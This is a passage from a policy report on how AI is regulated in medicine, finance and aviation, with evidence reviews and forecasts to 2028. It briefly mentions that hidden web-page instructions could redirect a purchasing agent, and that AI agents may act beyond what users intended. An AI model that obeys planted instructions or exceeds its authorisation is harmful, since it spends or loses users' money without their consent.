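On August 18, 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images instead of choosing from fixed outputs (FDA, 2026). The agency asked for comments on how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

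The paper assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. A program that drafts a letter for a doctor to sign would be low on both, while one that changes a patient's insulin dose by itself would be high on both. Doctronic's AI would rate higher on independence as it moved from phase one to phase three, even though its software and list of drugs stayed the same.

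This is a better guide to danger than intended use, which depends heavily on advertising. But the two axes alone would give the same score to a tool used in one clinic and a tool with 100 million users, even though a rare error in the second would hurt far more people. The paper also covers only products that count as medical devices, so it would not apply to an ordinary chatbot unless the FDA changed its view of what the developer intends.

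*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device makers sent the FDA hundreds of comments. Their interests differ in fairly predictable ways. A device maker that has paid for clinical trials gains if the FDA requires new competitors to run them too, while a technology company gains from a narrow definition of a medical device. Doctors have both safety and financial reasons to want a person in charge.

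New rules will probably take years. The FDA published a discussion paper in April 2019 on AI devices whose software changes after approval, and it issued final guidance on planning such changes in December 2024. At that pace, new guidance would arrive in 2032, but pressure from the industry and the White House could bring it much sooner.

### State limits on AI therapy

Some states have been stricter about therapy than about prescriptions. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists there may use AI for paperwork but may not let it make treatment decisions on its own. Nevada had already prohibited companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental healthcare.

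Utah chose to regulate mental health chatbots instead of banning them. Its 2025 law requires them to disclose that they are not human and limits what companies can do with users' information. Utah had already made an agreement with ElizaChat, a wellness app for teenagers, through its regulatory sandbox. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* describes a 30-day period in which the company could correct the app if it had conversations that only a licensed therapist may have.

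Bans on AI therapy have the same weakness as the FDA's device rules, because they depend largely on what a company says it offers. Ash, an app sold for therapy-like conversations, stopped accepting users in Illinois and urged them to write to their legislators. Its maker complained that the state's law still allowed general chatbots to have the same conversations. The complaint is self-interested but largely correct, since people in Illinois can still talk to ChatGPT about depression.

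Woebot, a therapy chatbot that had served about 1.5 million people, closed in June 2025 after its company had tried to get FDA approval. Its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the agency's requirements. Companies that avoided making medical claims stayed in the market, though their chatbots were less predictable than Woebot, which mostly used answers that people had written in advance.

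There is some evidence that a carefully designed chatbot can help people with mental health problems. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, in a randomised trial with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51 percent on average, considerably more than in the comparison group. But that group was on a waiting list, so the trial cannot show that Therabot works as well as a therapist. Researchers also monitored Therabot's messages, which nobody does for someone using a general chatbot at home.

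### Performance and harm

The strongest evidence for AI diagnosis comes from tests on written cases. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its system, MAI-DxO, with generalist doctors. Each started with limited information about a simulated patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the AI was right in 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors with reference materials were right in 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

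This design is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam because the AI has to decide what to ask. The emergency cases are also evidence against the objection that the AI is good only at rare diseases. But Microsoft tested its own product, and simulated patients answer clearly, remember their medicines and stay for their tests, which real patients don't always do. The doctors also worked without the colleagues and specialists they would normally consult on a difficult case. The difference in diagnostic accuracy is too large for these limitations to explain entirely, but the study did not measure whether patients recovered.

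Ordinary people using a good model may do much worse than the model does on its own. In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same chatbots identified one in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used other sources such as a search engine. Some users left out important details, and others overlooked good suggestions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

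Missed emergencies are the most obvious danger. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Health written cases covering many specialties and found that it underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of the emergencies. In some cases it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two when the patient needed a hospital immediately, and a person who gets such advice may have no reason to doubt it. The researchers chose cases to test the system's limits, so 52 percent is not the error rate for ordinary users.

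Clinicians can make fewer errors when AI checks their work. In a study that OpenAI helped run, Korom and colleagues (2025) examined almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where a system built on an OpenAI model warned some clinicians about possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the system. The study did not find a clear difference in how patients fared afterwards.

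Clinicians may also lose skill by relying on software. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights growths. Experienced doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of patients before its introduction and 22 percent afterwards. The study compared different periods, so another change may explain the drop, but the result is worrying for hospitals that expect doctors to catch the AI's mistakes.

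Reports of direct harm are mostly individual cases. In 2025, doctors described a man who developed bromide poisoning after replacing table salt with bromide, which ChatGPT had apparently suggested as a substitute for chloride. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. In January 2026, Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over harm to teenagers.

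Such cases cannot show how often chatbots cause or prevent harm. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them may have found help because of the chatbot. Nobody outside the company has the data to find out, which makes it difficult for a regulator to argue for or against a ban.

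### Forecasts to the end of 2028

The forecasts below for the United States are based on judgement rather than calculated. They depend heavily on what the Trump administration does, and its term ends three weeks after the forecast period.

There is about a 95 percent chance that the most widely used general chatbot will still answer adults' personal health questions at the end of 2028 without FDA clearance. It reaches people without anyone's approval. More people use it for health than ever used 23andMe, and they would notice its loss every week, whereas 23andMe's customers used the service once. Officials can easily justify leaving it alone under existing rules. An FDA warning letter to a major developer about ordinary health answers, or guidance that treated predictable medical use as intended use, would show that this estimate was too high.

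Lawsuits are a greater threat to developers than the FDA. There is perhaps a 45 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, a court will order a chatbot developer to pay damages for a user's death or physical injury. The chance would be higher if companies had less reason to settle. Damages would probably lead developers to make chatbots more cautious with teenagers and people in crisis, but not to end medical advice for everyone else. States are also likely to focus on those two groups.

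**Tools for clinicians.** There is about a 90 percent chance that American doctors will still be able to use AI for treatment advice without FDA clearance, under the 2016 exemption or something similar. Congress wrote the exemption into law, the FDA has just loosened its interpretation, and doctors already use these tools. Injured patients can also sue the licensed doctor. Hospitals and malpractice insurers are the main institutions that could restrict use. If several large insurers refused to cover decisions that doctors made with uncleared AI, use could fall quickly without any change in the law. Good evidence that doctors were losing skill would reduce use more slowly.

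**Autonomous diagnosis and prescribing.** There is about a 65 percent chance that, at the end of 2028, at least one state will have a working service in which AI renews or writes some prescriptions before any doctor reviews them. Utah wants to try this, but its approval is temporary. A pilot can run for one year with up to two one-year extensions, so Doctronic's would have to end by October 2028 unless the state changed the law or found another way to continue it. Nolla's could last until 2029.

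A move to the second phase with published evidence on patients' health would raise this estimate to about 80 percent. A serious injury would lower the estimate sharply, especially if the company hid the injury, as Cruise did. The chance that ten or more states will have such services is about 15 percent, because doctors' organisations have influence in every state and few legislatures have an office like Utah's.

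The FDA will probably continue to leave these services alone, with about a 10 percent chance that it sends a warning letter to a company in a state pilot or takes one to court. It will also keep authorising narrow diagnostic products such as IDx-DR. There is about a 10 percent chance that it will authorise an AI to diagnose patients across general medicine without a clinician. Microsoft's results suggest that the technology may be ready for a large trial well before any such authorisation. But the trial would have to follow real patients long enough to find the mistakes that a correct diagnosis on paper does not reveal, and no company has to run one while it can offer much the same advice through a chatbot.

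## AI in finance

A company can be licensed as a bank, broker or investment adviser, whereas only a person can hold a medical licence. A licensed financial firm can usually start using AI without asking its regulator first, but it remains responsible for the results. If a bank unlawfully rejects a borrower because of its software, the bank is liable even if another company supplied that software.

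A licensed firm that adopts AI is therefore rarely deploying ahead of regulation. The harder cases involve AI developers that have no financial licence but whose products advise people about money, trade shares or buy things.

### How regulators supervise banks' models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risk of banks losing money by relying on wrong or misused models. They expected banks to list their models, test each one before use, and have people who had not built it challenge its assumptions. Examiners could criticise a bank that ignored the guidance, so banks treated it much like a rule, although it was not law.

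The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the main banking agencies issued together, replaced earlier guidance in April 2026. It keeps most of that advice but mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor control of a model amounts to an unsafe practice. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions as well as giving answers. It therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that reads the same loan application. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on banks' use of AI and cancelled 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

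The exclusion is awkward because the OCC expects banks to consider using these newer systems for "material financial decisions", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). In November the agency partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named for the Trump administration's new term for AI. It advises examiners to consider what could go wrong and how much the bank has delegated, rather than how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts documents. But the framework creates no new expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out.

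State bank regulators have written their own guide for inspecting AI, with questions, document requests and risk tiers, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Pape also reports that states supervise about 79 percent of American banks. That share overstates their influence, because most of the largest banks have national charters.

### Credit decisions

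In consumer lending, the lender deploys the AI under its own licence or a partner bank's. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination and entitles a rejected applicant to specific reasons, normally within 30 days. "Your income is too low for this loan" may be enough, but "you did not reach our minimum score" is not.

A lender using a traditional scorecard can easily explain why it refused an applicant, because it can see which answers lowered the score most. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of variables, so lenders estimate how much each one contributed, and two reasonable methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for many lenders, told them in 2022 that a model's complexity was no excuse for failing to give specific reasons. It is still unclear how closely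 those reasons must match how the model works.

Upstart is the best precedent. The company began lending in 2014 through partner banks, using a model that considered applicants' education and work history as well as their credit records. In 2017 it obtained the CFPB's first no-action letter, a written statement that the bureau's staff did not intend to take action against it under the credit discrimination law. In return, it had to test its model and share the results. In 2019 the bureau reported the results of a comparison Upstart had run itself, in which its model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16 percent lower.

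Outsiders were more critical of Upstart's lending. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, requested quotes from Upstart for hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid almost $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart then agreed to let a civil rights law firm monitor its lending. The firm found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants much less often than white applicants, and identified a version that would narrow the gap. Upstart and the firm never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up to narrow it.

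In 2022, Upstart gave up its no-action letter from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau so it could change its model without waiting for the bureau's review. It kept lending without the letter, which had probably been most useful early on, when partner banks needed reassurance.

Better predictions do not necessarily make lending more equal. Fuster and colleagues (2022) compared a machine-learning model's predictions of default with those of a standard statistical model, using data on millions of American mortgages. The machine-learning model was more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from it.

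Language models can discriminate directly by race. Bowen and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real mortgage applications, varied the stated race and credit score, and asked leading models whether to approve the loan. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to avoid bias almost eliminated the gap in approvals. A real lender would not show the model an applicant's race, but names and addresses can reveal it.

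The CFPB has made some lending discrimination harder to challenge. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, its credit regulation had recognised disparate impact since 1977. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. The bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover it, and its new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Critics quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* are especially worried about AI. Their concern is reasonable, because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, and a rejected applicant then can't point to a biased loan officer.

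Lenders still face some risk. Rejected applicants can try to bring disparate-impact claims themselves, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) warns, and states have their own laws. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* cites a settlement between Massachusetts and the student lender Earnest over AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Earnest paid $2.5 million in 2025.

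The European Union's AI Act classes AI used to judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A company that supplies such a system must document it, control the quality of its data and allow for human oversight. The supplier generally assesses its own compliance, as American carmakers do, rather than seeking prior approval. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that a law postponing them came into force six days earlier. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new date as December 2, 2027.

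### Financial advice from chatbots

American law treats anyone in the business of giving paid advice about securities as an investment adviser, with some exceptions. An adviser must register with the SEC or a state and put its clients' interests first. Robo-advisers, which choose and manage a customer's investments automatically, accepted these rules from the start. Betterment and Wealthfront, two of the earliest, registered before offering the service to the public.

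Firms had little reason to enter the market before registering, because registration took little time or effort and was almost certain to succeed. To register, a firm files a form describing its business, fees and conflicts of interest, and the SEC normally decides within 45 days without testing the software.

The SEC then penalized robo-advisers under the ordinary rules. It fined Wealthfront $250,000 in 2018 for false statements about a tax-saving feature. In 2022 Charles Schwab paid $187 million. Its robo-adviser had kept part of clients' money in cash, from which Schwab profited, without properly explaining how this affected their returns. These cases suggest that existing law can deal with automated advice, but the Schwab settlement came seven years after the service opened.

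General chatbots have not followed the robo-advisers into licensing. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting some paying American subscribers connect their bank and investment accounts to ChatGPT. Quartz (2026) reported that the chatbot could analyse balances, debts and investments at more than 12,000 institutions but could not move money. OpenAI told the Miami Herald and other outlets that more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about money. The company holds no adviser's licence for this service. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Taps Plaid to Connect Bank Accounts* reports that OpenAI says the feature does not replace professional advice.

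It is unclear whether this disclaimer is enough. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a newsletter giving every reader the same investment advice did not have to register as an investment adviser. A chatbot's general explanation of index funds resembles such a newsletter, but a paid service that examines a subscriber's own portfolio looks much more like an adviser. Help with budgeting does not count as investment advice because it does not involve securities.

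SEC officials have so far not said whether an AI model would have to register. In February 2026 Brian Daly, who ran the division that oversees advisers, listed the question among the issues to settle, according to Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue*. Licensed advisers have been more cautious than OpenAI. Daly said fear of liability was slowing their adoption of AI, though he did not think the problem insurmountable (Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026)).

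Britain has gone a little further. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance by one of its executive directors. One of the review's main concerns is that a general chatbot can steer customers' choices without the duties that bind the regulated firms it competes with (TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*). In July the FCA promised to examine within three to six months which activities should need authorisation (A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*).

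There is little good evidence on the quality of chatbots' financial advice. Experts interviewed in *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (Bisaha, 2026) thought that chatbots could get the basics right but might struggle with nuance. In 2025 the British consumer group Which? asked several chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for tax-free savings. The limit was actually £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot pointed out the error. Newer models may do better, but this kind of mistake is dangerous because a user who makes it is unlikely to spot it in the answer.

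In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 19 percent said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt* (2026). This evidence is weak because the company behind the survey, Pearl.com, sells access to human professionals, and because people also lose money on good advice when markets fall.

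### Agents that trade

On May 27, 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents made by other companies to their accounts. The agents can buy and sell shares without the customer approving each trade (InvestmentNews, *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*, 2026). They can use only money the customer has put in a separate account, and the customer can disable them at any time. Robinhood has since added options and cryptocurrency. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists Webull, Public.com and eToro among the platforms offering related services.

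Robinhood, which lets AI agents trade stocks, has a broker's licence, but the agents' developers usually do not. Brokers must supervise trading and check orders before they reach the market. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* asks whether an autonomous agent can satisfy those rules. A developer might itself count as a broker if it is in the business of carrying out trades for others, or as an adviser if its agent chooses the trades.

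In June, seven House Democrats asked the SEC who is responsible when an AI agent used through a broker makes a mistake. They noted that brokers offering this service disclaimed any duty to supervise or audit the agents (Foster and Sherman, 2026). If a faulty agent loses an investor's money, the broker may therefore blame the developer, and the developer may blame the investor's instructions. The members asked for answers by July 31, including whether developers must register. They will have more influence from January 2027, when their party takes control of the House.

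The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, prefers to apply existing principles to AI, saying that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium" (Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI Strategy, Governance and the Discipline of Principles*). But he has also said that new rules might address how the definition of a broker applies to trading software (FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*). FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, has warned firms that AI agents may act beyond what a user intended, and it recommends tracking the agents' actions (The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*).

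In June 2025, the SEC withdrew its 2023 proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*. The rule would have required brokers and advisers to deal with conflicts of interest in software that influences investors, such as an app that encourages frequent trading because the broker profits from it. Critics complained that its definition of the technology was broad enough to include an Excel spreadsheet, according to Cohen Milstein's *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors’ AI Use*. They were right about its breadth, but the rule would not have solved the present problem, because it applied to brokers and advisers and not to unlicensed developers.

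Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, according to The Information, about one for every 400 customers. Many were experiments. Agents cannot do much damage to the market at that scale, but software can lose money quickly. In 2012 a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million for inadequate checks on its orders.

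### Agents that pay

Robinhood also introduced a credit card for agents that lets customers set spending limits and choose to approve every purchase (Robinhood, 2026). Mastercard and Visa have built their own systems for payments by agents. The bank that issues the card holds the licence, and the developer avoids the criminal penalties for unlicensed money transmission as long as it never handles the customer's money.

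American law is unclear about who pays when an AI agent makes a mistaken purchase. If a thief uses a credit card, the law limits the cardholder's loss to $50, but this protection does not normally cover purchases by someone the cardholder allowed to use the card. Suppose a customer asks an agent for a $200 flight and it buys one for $2,000. The bank can argue that the customer authorised the agent, and the airline has supplied exactly what the agent ordered. The customer can reply that nobody authorised that flight. Liability is also unclear if a fraudster hides instructions on a web page and the agent follows them.

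Card networks and banks have strong reasons to decide themselves who bears the loss when an AI agent makes a mistake, since few people will let an agent shop if they have to pay for its errors. Robinhood says its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. The OCC's framework covers payments, but it deals with how a bank controls its systems and leaves open who should bear the loss.

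### Many firms, one model

Regulators disagree mainly about what happens when everyone uses the same AI. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to keep banks' systems safe. A bank is responsible for its losses whatever caused them, and a rule written for today's models may soon be out of date. This argument is good for one bank's mistakes but weaker when banks using the same AI make the same mistakes.

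Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of good borrowers. If their errors are independent, all five will reject only one good borrower in 100,000. If they all use the same model in the same way, all five will reject one in ten. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so an examiner who looks at one lender at a time will find nothing wrong. In its new guidance, the Federal Reserve asks a bank to consider whether several of its own models rely on the same data or methods, but not whether its competitors rely on the same ones.

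The same problem could arise in trading if many agents sell at once. Two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2025), tested this by having language models play a classic trading game, in which each trader gets a private hint about whether an asset is valuable and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own hints than human players had, and so followed the crowd less. But each model received a separate hint. Thousands of agents that read the same news with the same model would in effect share a single hint, and could all make the same trade without copying anyone.

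Relying on a few suppliers is another risk, because an outage or cyberattack could affect many banks at once. In a 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey of British financial firms, three companies accounted for 44 percent of the outside model providers that firms named. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that American regulators are asking banks whether they can control autonomous systems, while European supervisors want better plans for recovering from a failure.

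State attorneys general want Congress to act on the threat AI poses to the financial system (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). In October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat cited the growing risks from AI in urging federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). No financial crisis has yet come from a shared AI model, so the case for new rules rests on reasoning and small experiments. But the first such crisis could be expensive, and asking banks which models they use would cost little by comparison.

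### What to expect by the end of 2028

These forecasts are judgements and, unless stated otherwise, concern the United States.

Licensed firms are in the safest position. There is about a 95 percent chance that banks will still be able to use AI to approve or refuse consumer loans without a regulator approving each model first, because they already have permission to lend and regulators can punish them afterwards. A large bank failure that investigators blamed on AI would lower this estimate. There is about a 60 percent chance that the federal banking agencies will jointly issue guidance covering generative AI, since they have promised to ask for information and the OCC has already written its framework. There is perhaps a 20 percent chance that courts will strike down the CFPB's new discrimination rule. Europe's credit-scoring duties have about an 80 percent chance of being in force, and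 the main risk is another postponement.

There is about a 90 percent chance that the most widely used unlicensed chatbot will still answer questions about users' own finances and that the SEC will not have ordered its developer to register. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for this, and the SEC's current leaders show little interest in stopping this. An SEC lawsuit against a smaller company for unregistered AI advice would be an early sign that this estimate was too high. There is about a 30 percent chance that a leading developer will register itself or a subsidiary as an adviser. Registration is cheap, as the robo-advisers found, and would let the company recommend particular investments openly. The main deterrent is the duty to put clients first, which would be awkward for a chatbot that also shows ads.

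Autonomous agents are easier to stop, because they reach the market through a few brokers and card issuers and so far have few users to defend them. But there is about an 80 percent chance that at least one large broker will still let outside agents trade without approval of each order. There is about a 30 percent chance that the SEC will adopt a rule or formal interpretation on when an agent's developer must register. A binding federal rule on who pays for an agent's mistaken purchases is less likely, at about 15 percent, because banks and card networks can settle most disputes privately.

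There is perhaps a 15 percent chance that a regulator will publicly blame AI agents for at least $100 million of customers' losses in a single episode. Brokers would probably suspend the service within days, and new rules would become much more likely. If the use of agents grew rapidly without such an episode, new rules would become less likely, because customers who relied on their agents would object to losing them.

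## AI in aviation

An aircraft maker has to satisfy the FAA that its software is safe before installing it, even if a pilot supervises it for the whole flight, whereas a bank can start using a new lending model and answer for its mistakes later. Tesla's argument that a human is in charge therefore does not remove the need for prior approval in aviation. Software used on the ground faces far fewer checks, and airlines and the FAA already use AI there.

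### How aircraft software gets approved

Engineers begin by asking what would happen if a function failed. For airliners, the FAA sorts the possible consequences into five classes and sets a rough limit on how often failures in each class may occur.

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |
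| Hazardous | Serious injuries, crew barely coping | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much heavier workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident history. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all systems together to cause at most one serious accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic faults, so they limited each to one occurrence per billion hours. Regulators also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

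These rates suit parts that wear out. A programming error instead produces the same fault every time the same conditions arise, so regulators do not assign software a failure rate. They require more rigorous development for software whose failure would be more dangerous, with Level A the strictest level.

Most of that work is tracing requirements. Suppose an aircraft must not stall while the autopilot is flying. Engineers turn this into a requirement for one system, such as lowering the nose when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. They then write detailed software requirements, for example that the program must compare two sensors and do nothing if they disagree. Each requirement must have code that implements it and a test that checks the code, and all code must trace back to a requirement. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome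 by itself.

### Three billion hours

A company that skipped the tracing and relied on flight experience instead would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to be 95 percent confident that its software fails less than once per billion hours. This assumes that failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, so the chance of flying T hours without one is e^(−λT). When λ is one in a billion, that chance falls to 5 percent at about 3 billion hours.

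Showing with 95% confidence that an AI system fails less than once in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need about 3,400 years to log those hours. The world's airliners together fly well under 100 million hours a year, so even they would need more than three decades. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument about ordinary software in 1993. Simulators can run faster than real time, but they include only the conditions that somebody thought to simulate.

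The target is looser for small aircraft. For the simplest single-engine planes, the FAA accepts one catastrophic fault per million flight hours. Demonstrating that rate would take 3 million flight hours, which ten aircraft flying continuously could complete in 34 years.

### Why a learned model fits badly

Testing alone cannot prove that an airliner's software is safe enough, so approval depends on the chain of requirements. Machine learning breaks that chain because, as the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains, a designer cannot derive the detailed requirements for a model that learned its task from data.

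The top requirement for a neural network that recognises runways in camera images is clear, but nobody writes the steps for meeting it. The network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of weights, numbers that training adjusts, and no engineer can point to the ones that deal with a wet runway at dusk. A tester can show the network a million pictures and still not know which picture would make it fail. Engineers also normally list the ways a part can go wrong and trace the consequences, but the FAA warns that a network's abnormal behaviour may not be identifiable in advance.

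The roadmap distinguishes learned models, which developers freeze before use, from learning models, which keep changing in service. Each new version of a learned model needs its own safety review. Learning models are harder to review because inspectors could never examine the version actually flying, and the FAA has made them a low priority.

One way around the problem is runtime assurance, in which a simple conventional program monitors the neural network and switches to a backup if the network's output passes a safe limit. The monitor and the backup, rather than the network, would then need the strictest approval. The roadmap raises the question of why a safe backup shouldn't be used all the time. Presumably the backup is safe but crude. It might level the wings and climb but be unable to find a runway, which an aircraft short of fuel would need.

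Machine learning already plays a limited role in aircraft. According to the roadmap, designers used it to develop the risk models in ACAS X, the latest standard for collision-avoidance systems. But the finished system uses fixed tables of numbers, which engineers can check much more thoroughly than a neural network.

### What the regulators are doing

The FAA is starting with individual projects and will develop general guidance later. A company proposes a use of AI, then agrees with the FAA on the required evidence in a document called an issue paper. The agency wants to begin with functions whose failure would have minor effects. In 2024 it thought international methods for approving high-risk learned systems "might be possible in three to five years", or between 2027 and 2029. It planned to publish position papers on particular uses in early 2026 and set no date for formal guidance.

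That guidance does not look close. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on September 28, 2026. A joint industry committee has been working on a standard for machine learning since 2019, but SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) shows that by August 2025 the committee had published only a statement of concerns and a taxonomy. A government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), concludes that safety-critical uses still require significant advances in assurance and certification. The research ended in September 2024, so the report may miss some recent progress.

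The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the general standard first. EASA (2026) divides AI into levels, from software that only processes information to Level 3 systems, which act with little or no human intervention. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first rules on AI trustworthiness, which cover evidence of safety, human oversight and ethics. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the rules apply to systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had published neither its replies nor a second proposal, due that year, that would apply the standard to particular parts of aviation.

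For Level 3, EASA has only a draft concept paper, issued in June 2026. EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050 (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*), while the FAA gives no dates for adoption.

Under Europe's method, companies should learn earlier what evidence to provide, but nobody has yet tried the standard on many real products. Each company negotiates its own terms under the American method, and the next one may learn little from them.

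### Flying with fewer pilots

European rules require two pilots on any jet airliner. Aircraft manufacturers asked EASA to consider letting one pilot fly during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. EASA commissioned a study, including experiments in A320 and A350 simulators, to assess whether the change could be as safe as current practice.

When one pilot flies while the other rests, one of the main challenges is to detect when the flying pilot is incapacitated and to limit the risk when that happens. Waking the resting pilot in an emergency also causes problems. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes crews who struggled to work as a team again after an interrupted rest, partly because the resting pilot had missed so much. Earlier research suggested that grogginess after waking can last up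 to 35 minutes. The simulator tests did not detect an effect of grogginess on performance, but they had few participants. Many pilots also found it unrealistic to wait out a fixed recovery period while a colleague dealt with a problem alone.

Pilots may have little time to respond when an autopilot disconnects, as in the 2009 crash of Air France 447. The captain was resting when ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. He returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half later, and two other pilots were at the controls throughout, but the aircraft hit the Atlantic within five minutes of the disconnection, killing all 228 people aboard.

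*EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (Gilbert, 2025) quotes the study's conclusion that equal safety could not be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits. FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, welcomed this as stalling the whole idea. The association has jobs to protect, and the finding is narrower than its response suggests. The researchers could not judge whether the systems meant to support a lone pilot would work, because manufacturers had not given them the details.

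EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that can detect an incapacitated pilot, and to first prove its benefits with two pilots aboard. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois thinks projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly may stay at the research stage for years.

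### Companies seeking approval

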